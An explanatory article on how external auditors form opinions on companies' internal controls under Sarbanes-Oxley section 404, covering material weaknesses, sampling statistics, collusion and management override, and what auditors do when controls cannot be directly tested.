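# Credibility of external audit opinions on controls that auditors cannot fully test

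## What an auditor's opinion on internal controls says

An audit opinion on internal controls is a signed public statement by an independent accounting firm on whether a company's safeguards against errors in its accounts were working. Most large companies listed in the United States have had to obtain one every year since 2004. The auditor examines only some of the safeguards, and only some of the occasions on which employees used them, so the opinion always covers more than the auditor tested. Investors rely on these opinions anyway, and lawmakers and AI companies have begun to apply the same approach to AI developers' safety controls. How credible an opinion is depends first on what the auditor is claiming, which is narrower and more technical than the word "effective" suggests.

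An internal control is a procedure, technical or human, that a company runs to prevent or detect a specified failure. At a wholesaler with several hundred suppliers, for example, a clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record before paying it, and holds the payment if the three disagree. Accountants call this a preventive control. At the end of each month, a manager who has no part in making payments traces that month's payments back to the delivery records. This is a detective control, which catches what the clerk let through. If neither worked, the wholesaler could pay for goods that never arrived and show stock in its accounts that it does not own, and an investor reading those accounts would have no way of noticing.

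### Enron, WorldCom and section 404

The energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its losses look like profits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the financial statements of both companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work.

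Section 404 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 7262) divides the work on controls between the company and its auditor. Under 404(a), management must accept responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and publish an assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Under 404(b), the firm that audits the company's accounts must "attest to, and report on" that assessment. In an attestation, an independent practitioner reports on a subject, or on someone's claim about it, measured against stated criteria. Congress barred a separate engagement for this attestation, so the same firm audits both the accounts and the controls. Read literally, 404(b) requires the auditor to review management's assessment, but the PCAOB's rules go further and require an opinion on the controls themselves.

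Many listed companies are exempt from this second step, the auditor's attestation. Smaller companies objected early on to its cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, and Congress exempted the smallest in 2010 and "emerging growth companies" in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, defines the size classes used for the 2010 exemption. Generally, a company needs the attestation once its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, reaches $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. Emerging growth companies are recently listed businesses with annual revenue below $1.235 billion, and they lose their exemption no later than five years after listing.

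On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the attestation, keeping it only for those that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have filed public reports for at least 60 months. According to SEC estimates in Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, the exempt size class would grow from 51.9% of registrants to 80.7%, and 26.7% of registrants would no longer face a requirement that applies to them now. The companies still covered would account for about 93.5% of total public float, and the SEC could adopt the change as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*. Management at every company would still have to make its own assessment. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) told the SEC in a comment letter that its authority to grant such a large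 exemption is at best unclear, and that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies as a temporary on-ramp. As of October 2026 the proposal is pending and the current rules still apply.

### How the auditor reaches an opinion

Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), whose core has changed little since then. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 revises the planning paragraph and adds one paragraph at the end, but does not change the steps below. The auditor works from the top down, from the published accounts to individual procedures, and must assess the controls against the same recognised framework that management used. Most companies use the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO).

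The auditor first chooses the significant accounts, which are those with a reasonable possibility of containing a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors. At the wholesaler, stock and money owed to suppliers would qualify, but petty cash would not. Each significant account involves assertions that could be false. For stock, these are that it exists, that the company owns it, that its value is right, and that nothing is missing from the list. The auditor also looks at controls that span the whole company, such as the conduct of top management, the board's audit committee, and the year-end closing of the books. If these are strong, the auditor may be able to do less testing of the controls over individual accounts.

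For each relevant assertion, the auditor then asks what could go wrong, and where. The auditor usually does this through a walkthrough, which means following a single purchase from the order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asking the people at each important step what they are supposed to do. Walkthroughs often reveal a missing control before testing starts.

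The auditor next selects and tests the controls that matter to the conclusion about each assertion, and may leave redundant ones untested. If the manager's monthly review at the wholesaler is precise enough to catch any material error in payments, the auditor can test that review and skip the clerk's matching. The PCAOB does not require enough evidence to support an opinion on each individual control, because the opinion covers the system as a whole.

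Testing has two parts. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if competent people ran it as described, and interviews, documents and a walkthrough ordinarily settle it. Operating effectiveness is whether people did in fact run it that way, and whether they had the authority and skill to do so. The PCAOB ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

- inquiry: asking the clerk whether she matches invoices
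- observation: watching her do it
- inspection: looking at invoices for her signature and the attached delivery notes
- re-performance: taking invoices that she has already approved and repeating the comparison

Auditors can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. They need more evidence for a riskier control, which they can get by using stronger kinds of test, testing more instances, or testing closer to year-end. A deviation, which is a tested instance in which the control did not operate as prescribed, does not automatically mean the control is ineffective, because even an effective control can fail occasionally.

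Auditors may reduce their own testing in several ways. They may use the work of the company's internal auditors if those people are competent and objective enough, though to a lesser extent where the risk is high. They may also draw on what they learned in earlier years. For a fully automated control, they need not repeat the previous year's tests if they verify that the program has not changed since they last tested it and if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. However, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. They must also test a control directly and may not infer that it works merely because the accounts contain no errors, since a company can have correct accounts for years simply because nobody made a large mistake.

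Before signing, the auditor collects management representations, which are written statements by the company that serve as evidence. In them, management confirms that it has disclosed every control deficiency its own evaluation found and describes any fraud involving senior managers. If management refuses to provide these statements, the auditor cannot issue an opinion.

### When a deficiency becomes a material weakness

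Almost every audit finds some control deficiencies, and the published opinion depends on whether the auditor judges that they amount to a material weakness. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

The test combines likelihood and size. "Reasonable possibility" is a low threshold, taken from the accounting rules on contingencies, that covers anything more likely than remote. The auditor need not put a percentage on it. To judge size, the auditor looks at the sums exposed to the deficiency, now and in the coming period, and considers how large an error could go undetected. The grade does not depend on whether an error has actually occurred, just as a warehouse with a broken lock is insecure even when nobody steals from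 it.

Suppose that the wholesaler pays its suppliers $60 million a year and that the auditor treats an error of $600,000 as material. (The figures are invented.) Testing brings up two deficiencies:

1. To save time, clerks have stopped matching invoices under $10,000 with delivery records, although the company's procedure covers all invoices. The control is sound on paper and fails in operation.
2. The manager's monthly review, as the company wrote it, covers only payments of $10,000 or more. Here the design is at fault.

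Either deficiency alone looks minor. The manager would catch the clerks' omissions within weeks if she reviewed every payment, and the limit on her review would hardly matter if the clerks matched every invoice. Together, the deficiencies leave invoices under $10,000 with no check, and those invoices total $9 million a year. An error rate of about 7% would reach $600,000. Payments are also an obvious target for fraud, and any employee who knows the limit could keep false invoices below it. An auditor would have good grounds to call the combination a material weakness, even if every small invoice so far has been genuine.

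A compensating control can make the finding less severe if it is precise enough. Suppose the finance director compares total purchases with a reliable budget each month and investigates any excess above $25,000. She could miss at most $300,000 in a year, half the material amount, so the auditor could reasonably downgrade the finding. If she investigates only excesses above $200,000, she could miss as much as $2.4 million, and the comparison would not justify a downgrade.

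Some findings point to a material weakness by themselves: fraud of any size by senior management, a restatement of earlier accounts to correct a material error, a material error found by the auditor that the company's controls would have missed, or an ineffective audit committee. The auditor must also consider whether the findings would stop a prudent official from being reasonably confident in the company's records. This takes judgement, so two competent auditors could grade the wholesaler's case differently if they disagreed about how likely a 7% error rate is.

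| Grade | What it means | Whom the auditor tells in writing | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time | Management | None |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee | None |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material misstatement gets through | Management and the audit committee | Adverse |

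An investor who reads the published opinion learns only whether the auditor found a material weakness in the company's controls. A company with a dozen significant deficiencies but no material weakness gets the same wording as a company with neither.

### What the signature covers

In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" as of a named date. Even if most controls worked, a single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion, which states that the controls were not effective. A company can receive an adverse opinion on its controls and a clean opinion on its accounts, for instance when the auditor's own checks of the balances found no material error.

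The remaining outcome is a disclaimer, in which the auditor states that the work was not sufficient to support any opinion. The PCAOB allows an opinion only if nothing restricted the scope of the audit, so an auditor who could not carry out the necessary procedures must disclaim or withdraw. A disclaimer must not list the procedures performed, because the list might reassure readers and lead them to overlook the missing opinion. If the limited work exposed a material weakness, the auditor must still describe it.

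Clean and adverse opinions both rest on reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. (In some other engagements auditors give limited assurance, a lower level, usually in the form "nothing came to our attention".) Effective controls give only reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, and the auditor obtains only reasonable assurance that the controls are effective. The standard does not quantify either assurance, so a reader cannot derive a probability from the text of a clean opinion alone.

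The opinion describes the controls on one day, normally the last of the fiscal year. The auditor needs evidence that they worked for a sufficient period before that day, but the period can be shorter than the year. If the wholesaler's matching control was broken in February and the company replaced it in September, the auditor can still give a clean opinion as of 31 December, provided the new control ran long enough to be tested. The auditor doesn't have to test the old control for that purpose, so the opinion doesn't show whether the controls worked in March.

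A clean opinion also doesn't mean the company is free of fraud. Auditors assess the risk of fraud and the controls against it, but employees who collude can defeat a control that passes every test. If the clerk and the warehouse foreman agree to record deliveries that never came, the invoices will still match the delivery records. Senior managers can also override controls, as WorldCom's did when they had staff move costs in the ledger.

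The opinion also does not cover deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. The auditor does not have to search for them, and so is not allowed to issue a report stating that the audit noted none. Every report includes a warning that controls may become inadequate in the future as conditions change or compliance with them deteriorates. Where the SEC permits it, a company can leave certain parts of its business out of the assessment, and the auditor may then leave them out too, as long as the report discloses the exclusion.

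### DeAngelo's measure of audit quality

None of this tells a reader how likely a clean opinion is to be right. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, supplied the definition that researchers still use most. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, quote it: audit quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols,

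Q = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

where both probabilities apply to a client that does have a breach. For an opinion on controls, the breach is a material weakness. The first factor depends on skill, effort and access to evidence. The second depends mostly on independence, the auditor's freedom from interests that would make silence attractive.

Because the two factors multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness and that auditors never raise a false alarm (the numbers are again invented). If auditors discover 70 of the weaknesses and report 56 of them, Q is 0.56. The other 44 companies receive clean opinions along with the 900 sound ones, so 4.7% of clean opinions are wrong. If the auditors instead find all 100 weaknesses but report only half, Q falls to 0.50 and 5.3% of clean opinions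 are wrong. The opinions are less reliable despite the better testing, and readers could not tell from the wording. The error rate also depends heavily on how many companies have weaknesses. With 100 in 1,000, even an auditor with a Q of zero would be right 90% of the time.

Q is "market assessed" because outsiders cannot watch an audit. They estimate Q largely from the auditor's name. DeAngelo expected large firms to deserve more trust, since a firm with many clients has more to lose if it is caught giving in to one of them. Simunic and Stein found parts of this argument vague, particularly the step from having more to lose to being better at discovering a breach. Their criticism is fair, because fear of losing other clients is a plausible reason to report a known problem but a weaker explanation of why an auditor would find it.

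*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. That definition is broader and probably closer to what investors want. DeAngelo's is more useful for judging an opinion, because it separates an auditor who missed a problem from one who found it but did not report it.

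Complaints against auditors allege failures of both discovery and reporting. Rajgopal and colleagues catalogued the allegations in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 investor lawsuits. The most common, in 200 cases, was failure to gather sufficient competent evidence, which bears on discovery. Failure to express an appropriate opinion (156 cases) and lack of independence (122) bear more on reporting, although an auditor who missed a problem will also have signed the wrong opinion. Many cases contain several allegations. Nearly all the cases were settled, so these are counts of allegations that courts rarely tested.

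## How much a sample of tests can show

Auditors are most often accused of gathering too little evidence. When employees perform a control thousands of times a year, statistics can help determine how much is enough. Suppose the wholesaler pays 20,000 invoices a year and the clerk should match every one. (The wholesaler's figures are again invented.) An auditor repeats the match for 59 randomly chosen invoices, 0.3% of the total, and finds nothing wrong. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the clerk failed on fewer than 5% of the invoices, or 1,000. The clerk could still have failed on hundreds.

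### Attribute sampling and its formula

Auditors call this method attribute sampling, because they record only whether each item has an attribute, here a correct match, and not how much money is involved. Before drawing the sample, the auditor settles four things:

- the population: every occasion on which the control should have operated, in this case the 20,000 invoices
- the deviation: what counts as a failure. In its audit manual GAO (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled
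- the tolerable deviation rate: the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control
- the confidence level: how sure the auditor wants to be that the true rate does not exceed the tolerable one

If the control fails on a proportion p of occasions, a randomly chosen item is free of deviations with probability 1 − p, and n items are all free of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a control that fails at exactly the tolerable rate to have only a small chance of passing, namely 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

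n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 95% and p at 5%, n is 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The table shows how many deviation-free tests the auditor needs for other values of C and p.

| Tolerable rate | Tests at 90% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free tests an auditor needs is about 3 divided by the tolerable failure rate, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher takes about 30,000 tests.

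The same formula also gives the failure rate that a given number of tests can rule out. Twenty-five tests without a deviation put an upper bound on the failure rate of about 11% at 95% confidence, or about 9% at 90%. A control that fails a fifth of the time would almost never pass all 25 tests. One that fails 5% of the time would pass them all 28% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time would do so about 60% of the time (0.98^25 ≈ 0.60). With samples of this size, auditors will usually detect a control that employees have largely abandoned but will often miss occasional lapses.

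The formula has no term for the size of the population, so 59 clean tests support the same claim about 20,000 invoices as about 20 million. The auditor needs noticeably fewer tests only when the sample is more than about 10% of the population, according to GAO. At the wholesaler, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 15,500 tests instead of the formula's 30,000, but that would still mean testing most of the year's invoices.

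The confidence level is the chance that the test would have exposed a control failing at the tolerable rate, not the probability that a control which passed is sound. Even the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, misreads it in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a comparison of seven large firms' methods, which says that a 95% level for an account balance means a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. The probability that a control which passed is sound also depends on how common bad controls are. Suppose bad controls fail 5% of the time and good controls never fail. A test of 45 items would then catch about 90% of bad controls. If half of all controls are bad, 9% of those that pass are bad, but if nine in ten are bad, the figure rises to 47%.

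### The samples auditors use

The US standard on sampling, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, leaves sample sizes to the auditor's judgement. Under the standard, a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests contribute evidence. An auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the true rate is below 5%, but one who finds two may consider the risk of a higher rate unacceptable. The standard doesn't specify how to treat a single deviation. A control that fails 5% of the time has a 19% chance of showing at most one deviation in 60 tests, which is a high risk for an auditor who wanted 95% confidence.

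Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked sampling experts at six international firms which values they use. Auditors at the five firms that gave numbers typically plan for zero deviations, with 90–95% confidence and tolerable deviation rates between 5% and 10%, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm used confidence levels as low as 60%, possibly for audits that do not include an opinion on controls.

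The *Sampling theory* page from the software vendor Wolters Kluwer gives 30 tests as typical guidance for a daily control, while GAO uses 45 for any control that operates more often than weekly. For other frequencies, the FRC compared its seven firms with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sampling guide, which six of them draw on.

| How often the control operates | Seven UK firms | AICPA guide |
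|---|---|---|
| Many times a day | 10–60 | varies with the rate and confidence chosen |
| Weekly | 4–11 | 5–9 |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Quarterly | 1–3 | 2 |

The firms rarely use the extremes of 10 and 60. The seventh firm does not base its sample sizes on a statistical model, and some of the others had trouble at first explaining how they derived theirs from one.

The small samples used for infrequent controls are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose the auditor tests a manager's monthly review of payments in two months chosen at random. If she skipped the review in three months of the year, the auditor has a 55% chance of picking two months in which she did it. Even if she skipped eight months, the chance is 9%, so two clean tests cannot exclude that possibility at 95% confidence. No sample in the table justifies concluding that a control worked every time because it worked in the sampled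 instances, though Wolters Kluwer describes this as the logic behind the usual sample sizes. The better defence is that auditors have other evidence, including walkthroughs, interviews and their own checks of the account balances. GAO gives this as its reason for accepting 90% confidence.

An auditor who expects an occasional deviation can allow for it by starting with a larger sample. GAO requires 45 items if the auditor will accept no deviations, 78 if the auditor will accept one, and 105 for two. Two of the firms in the FRC review increase the sample from 25 items to 40 to allow for one deviation.

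According to Christensen and colleagues, auditors who find a deviation they did not plan for have three options: test more items, look for another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control is ineffective and do more work on the accounts. Two of the six firms let auditors double the sample and accept the control if the extra items are clean, which makes a bad control more likely to pass. With 22 items and a tolerable rate of 10%, a control failing at exactly that rate passes 9.8% of the time, and the option to double raises this to 12.2%. The increase is modest, but it takes the risk above 10%, so the auditor can no longer claim 90% confidence. GAO tells its auditors not to use the standard tables to evaluate such extra items and generally to consult a sampling specialist first. An expert at another firm objected on more practical grounds that the larger sample would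 probably turn up more deviations.

### Why one test can be enough for an automated control

Sampling suits the clerk because her care may vary from day to day. A program that performs the same comparison follows the same instructions for every invoice. If it blocks one invoice that bills for more goods than arrived, it will block the next one too, so repeating the test adds almost nothing. The auditor can therefore test one example of each kind of case that matters, such as a wrong price, a wrong quantity or a missing delivery record. Testing 59 ordinary invoices would be less useful, because they could all pass while the program mishandled every credit note. In a similar example from the PCAOB, a control's designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, so the control stops being effective once credits appear.

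A single test shows how the program worked on the day of the test. To rely on it for the rest of the year, the auditor needs evidence that the program stayed the same and kept running. That evidence comes from the controls over program changes, access and computer operations, which auditors call IT general controls because they protect a company's computer systems as a whole. The US Defense Department's *FIAR Guidance* (2017), written to prepare the department's own organisations for audit, also includes contingency planning and segregation of duties (dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone) among these controls.

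Settings and data matter as much as code. If the wholesaler's program accepts price differences of up to 2%, an employee who changes that setting to 50% has disabled the control without changing the code.

Under the same conditions, the auditor can rely on the result in later years, a practice called benchmarking. It works best for stable programs, especially purchased software whose vendor does not let customers change the code. The PCAOB sets no interval for repeating the original test. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) gives the usual interval as three years, or less after a significant configuration change, and typically excludes from benchmarking high-risk areas such as revenue.

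This shortcut still depends on sampling, because people approve program changes and grant access, and auditors sample those approvals. If the wholesaler made 400 program changes in a year and the auditor tested 25, the sample would have a 94% chance of missing a single unapproved change to the matching program, even though that change could affect every later invoice.

### Where the assumptions fail

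The formula is valid only if the auditor selects items at random. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying not to favour some over others. Only one of the five requires a larger sample for haphazard selection. People are not very good at this, and a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds. The FRC found audit teams whose sample calculator showed "random" when they had chosen items haphazardly.

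Missing paperwork could also bias a sample, since the invoices that the clerk never matched are likely to be the ones with no delivery record on file. To deal with this, GAO and the PCAOB ordinarily have auditors count an item as a deviation if they cannot test it in any way.

The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. If the wholesaler's treasurer sometimes pays suppliers by bank transfer outside the invoice system, a sample drawn from that system cannot include those payments. To find them, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the bank statements. For some controls, there is no list to sample from. According to the PCAOB, sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documents behind or that depend mainly on segregation of duties.

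Textbook derivations usually assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Real failures cluster, and GAO names changes in key staff and seasonal peaks among the causes. Suppose that a temporary worker replaced the clerk for three weeks in August and matched no invoices, leaving about 6% of the year's invoices unchecked. This clustering does no harm if the auditor draws 59 invoices at random from the whole year, since the sample would miss August's failures only 3% of the time, but a sample from only June and October would always miss them. Clustering also matters if the auditor pulls whole batches. If the clerk tends to match either all or none of a day's invoices, 60 invoices from five days amount to little more than five observations.

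When an auditor relies on two controls together, it also matters whether their errors are independent. If a clerk misses 10% of bad invoices and a manager misses 10% of those that reach her, only 1% get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If both approve any invoice from a familiar supplier, close to 10% could get past both.

An earlier sample supports a claim about year-end only if the control has stayed the same. Auditors do much of their testing before year-end and then decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. The PCAOB allows them to rely on inquiry alone for those months when the risk is low, although inquiry alone is never enough to establish that a control works in the first place. If the wholesaler hired a new clerk in November, a clean sample from January to September would provide little evidence about her work.

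Finally, the auditor may examine a failure without recognising it. The clerk's initials on an invoice show that she signed it, but she may have signed without comparing anything. If the auditor recognises only half of all real failures, 59 clean tests rule out only a failure rate of 10% or more, rather than 5% or more. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it would remain even if the auditor examined every item. The PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible, but the auditor can't use the formula to check whether they have.

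### Collusion and management override

An employee who wants to cheat can choose when to do it. Auditors make it harder for her to predict what they will check by selecting invoices at random and varying the tests from year to year. But if she cheats rarely, a sample will probably miss it anyway. If she slips ten false invoices into the 20,000, a sample of 59 has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

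Collusion is even harder to detect because the control operates as prescribed. If the clerk and the warehouse foreman invent a delivery, an auditor who repeats the match gets the same result as the clerk and records a success. Testing all 20,000 invoices would still produce a deviation rate of zero, because the false ones are not deviations under the auditor's definition. The auditor would need evidence outside the two employees' control, such as a stock count or confirmation from the supplier.

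A sample can also miss management override, because the override may bypass the control being tested. For example, a finance director might order staff to enter $5 million of extra sales directly in the ledger after the month has closed. The entry never passes through invoice matching, so the auditor's clean result for that control is correct but doesn't cover the entry. The people best placed to order such entries also oversee the controls and sign the management representations.

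The PCAOB treats collusion and management override as inherent limitations of internal control, which a company can reduce but not eliminate, and warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. Auditors must therefore evaluate controls aimed at override. These may include controls over late or unusual ledger entries, transactions outside the normal course of business, dealings with related parties and management's major estimates, and measures that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results. At a small company, where the owner may take part in the bookkeeping, the main protection may be closer oversight by the audit committee. Evaluating these controls helps auditors focus on the places where override is likely, but it does not give them a failure rate they could put a bound on.

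The deviation rate in a sample understates the importance of a deliberate deviation, because one forged approval in 60 items gives the same rate as one forgotten approval. The PCAOB tells auditors to look into the cause of each deviation, and an intentional one ordinarily calls for a much wider investigation.

### Failure rates and the size of the harm

Even when every assumption holds, the formula bounds only how often a control fails. A skipped match counts as one deviation whether the invoice is for $40 or $600,000. Attribute sampling requires this because the auditor must select items without regard to their dollar amount.

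The PCAOB notes that a deviation causes an error in the accounts only if the transaction was also wrong, so errors should be rarer than deviations. The expected loss from a control's failures is therefore a product of four numbers:

expected loss = uses of the control × failure rate × share of those failures where there was something to catch × average loss

Suppose the clerk fails to match 5% of the wholesaler's 20,000 invoices, 1% of the unmatched invoices are wrong, and the average error is $500. The expected loss is then a trivial $5,000 a year. If the average error were $50,000, the auditor's sample would look the same, but the expected loss would be $500,000, close to the $600,000 that the auditor treats as material.

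A very low failure rate can also hide a large loss. If the clerk's only mistake all year is to let through a false invoice for $600,000, her failure rate is 0.005%, far below any rate an auditor would call intolerable. A random sample of 59 invoices has a 0.3% chance of including that one.

Auditors have a partial remedy for this when they test account balances. They check every item large enough to be material by itself, a practice that all six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage. This works because the amounts are listed before testing begins. Auditors cannot do the same where nothing identifies the dangerous cases in advance, as may be true of some AI safety controls. They do consider the size of a possible error when deciding whether a deficiency is a material weakness, but only for deficiencies that have already been found.

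## What auditors do when a control cannot be tested

Some controls leave no records for an auditor to sample, and others are run by outside companies that refuse the auditor access. Suppose a wholesaler's finance director interviews every new supplier and turns away any that seem dubious, but keeps no notes. Suppose also that a logistics company stores a third of the wholesaler's stock in its own warehouse and does not let customers' auditors in. The interviews keep out fictitious suppliers, and the logistics company's procedures protect millions of dollars' worth of goods, so the auditor cannot ignore either control and must find other evidence or give no opinion.

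Readers of a clean audit opinion usually cannot tell whether the auditor tested directly or used a substitute procedure. Under PCAOB guidance, auditors who could not carry out the usual checks on stock or customers' debts need not mention the omission or the replacement in their report if other procedures satisfied them. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) adds that an auditor who missed a stock count and found other evidence should not use language that implies a qualification.

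### Statements from management and staff

A management representation is the easiest substitute to obtain. For example, the finance director can state in writing that she interviewed every new supplier. The PCAOB counts such statements as evidence, but not as a replacement for the procedures an auditor needs to support an opinion. They mostly confirm what managers have already told the auditor and reduce misunderstandings. They give little protection against dishonesty, because a manager who lied to the auditor can just as easily sign a false letter. An honest manager may also be wrong, for instance if her staff stopped running a control without telling her.

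Inquiry works better when the auditor can compare several people's answers. For example, the auditor could ask each buyer separately which suppliers the finance director rejected, then look for those names in old e-mails. This would still prove little if the buyers know about the director's supplier interviews only from her.

Observation lets the auditor see a control in use, which helps when the control leaves no documents. At a small company with informal records, the PCAOB accepts that inquiry combined with observation might provide sufficient evidence. But people behave differently when an auditor is in the room. A director may question one supplier thoroughly while the auditor watches, then skip the next ten interviews.

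### Internal auditors and outside specialists

The wholesaler's internal auditor may have sat in on 20 interviews during the year, which gives much better evidence than a single visit. The external auditor may also use work by other employees, or by outsiders working under the direction of management or the audit committee. The PCAOB rules out anyone with low competence or low objectivity because, as in DeAngelo's formula, strength in one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If the finance director sets the internal auditor's pay, the internal auditor has a reason not to report that the director skipped interviews, and the external auditor cannot go back and repeat them.

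Specialists help when the auditor lacks the knowledge to judge the evidence. A laboratory can test whether drums in a warehouse contain the chemical on the label, but the result depends on which drums it receives. If warehouse staff choose the drums, they can send only correctly labelled ones. Some retailers, hospitals and car dealers hire outside firms to count their stock, but such a firm can count every item correctly without knowing whether the company owns it.

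### Reports on service providers

For the stock at the logistics company, the auditor may be able to use a report by that company's own auditor (the service auditor). The logistics company pays for one examination and gives the report to all its customers. US accountants call it a SOC 1 report when customers' financial auditors use it to decide whether they can rely on the provider's controls. SOC 2 reports are for a wider range of users who want detailed information about a provider's controls, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents US audit firms.

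These reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the service auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed at one date. In a type 2 report, the service auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and results. Suppose the logistics company requires two employees to sign for every pallet that leaves the building. A type 1 report dated 30 June could correctly call this control well designed even if staff had often skipped the second signature in May. The PCAOB does not accept a report without tests of operation as evidence that controls operated.

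A type 2 report is much stronger, but the wholesaler's auditor still has to check several things:

- The period: if the tests end in September and the wholesaler's year ends in December, three months remain uncovered. The auditor must ask the wholesaler's management about changes at the provider, though management may not know of any.
- The scope: the service auditor may have tested a different warehouse, or different controls from those that matter to the wholesaler.
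- The customer's part: some provider controls work only if the customer does something too. If the wholesaler never tells the logistics company which employees have left, a former employee may still be able to order goods out.
- The service auditor: the wholesaler's auditor must inquire about this firm's reputation, competence and independence.

If the report is not enough, the auditor can test the wholesaler's own checks on the provider, such as its comparison of the provider's stock statements with delivery records, or try to arrange a visit to the provider. An auditor who relies on the report should not refer to it in the opinion on controls. As a result, investors do not learn how much of the evidence came from another firm.

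### Company data and supervising controls

Auditors often depend on data that the company itself produces. The manager who reviews the wholesaler's payments each month works from a list that the accounting system generates. If the list leaves out the treasurer's bank transfers, an auditor who tests only her review will conclude that it works. The auditor therefore also needs to check the list for missing payments and trace its entries back to invoices to find wrong ones.

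A higher-level control may stand in for the interviews, just as the manager's payment review can stand in for the clerk's matching. Suppose a manager checks all new suppliers against the public company register every quarter and visits their addresses. If this check is precise enough, the auditor can test it instead. If the manager only asks the finance director whether she held the interviews, the PCAOB lets the auditor reduce other testing but not drop it.

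A control that checks another control is hard to interpret if it never finds anything. If a manager's quarterly check has found no fictitious suppliers in three years, the interviews used to vet suppliers may be working well, or the manager may not be checking properly. To find out, the auditor can repeat the check on some suppliers or look for a case in which it caught a problem. The same person should not run both controls, because a finance director who colludes with a supplier would approve that supplier both times.

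### Why disclaimers are rare

If the substitutes do not provide enough evidence and no other control covers the same risk, the auditor faces a scope limitation and must withdraw or disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB lets the auditor issue the disclaimer without finishing the audit, once it is clear that the evidence will be insufficient. The auditor should also notify management and the audit committee in writing. If management caused the limitation by refusing to sign its representations, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust management's other statements, including those about the accounts.

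Auditors could once give a qualified opinion on controls when the scope was limited, a milder option allowed by the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the 2004 predecessor of the current rules. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* still allows such opinions on financial statements, but the SEC treats an audit with this qualification as not meeting its rules.

Auditors disclaimed opinions on some companies' controls in the first year of section 404. Compliance Week printed the wording of five disclaimers from 2005, including those at the computer maker Cray and the gas-detector maker RAE Systems. In at least four of the five cases, management had not finished or had not reported its own assessment. Nasdaq threatened to delist several companies that received disclaimers, then decided that a disclaimer did not break its rules. A securities lawyer predicted that the number of disclaimers would fall each year.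 By about 2017, *Review Notes* from Audit Analytics, a firm that tracks company filings, listed disclaimers among the opinions that accountants read about but rarely see. Adverse opinions are much more common. Auditors gave 257 in fiscal 2022, or 7.6% of their opinions on controls, according to *SOX 404 Disclosures A Nineteen Year Review*.

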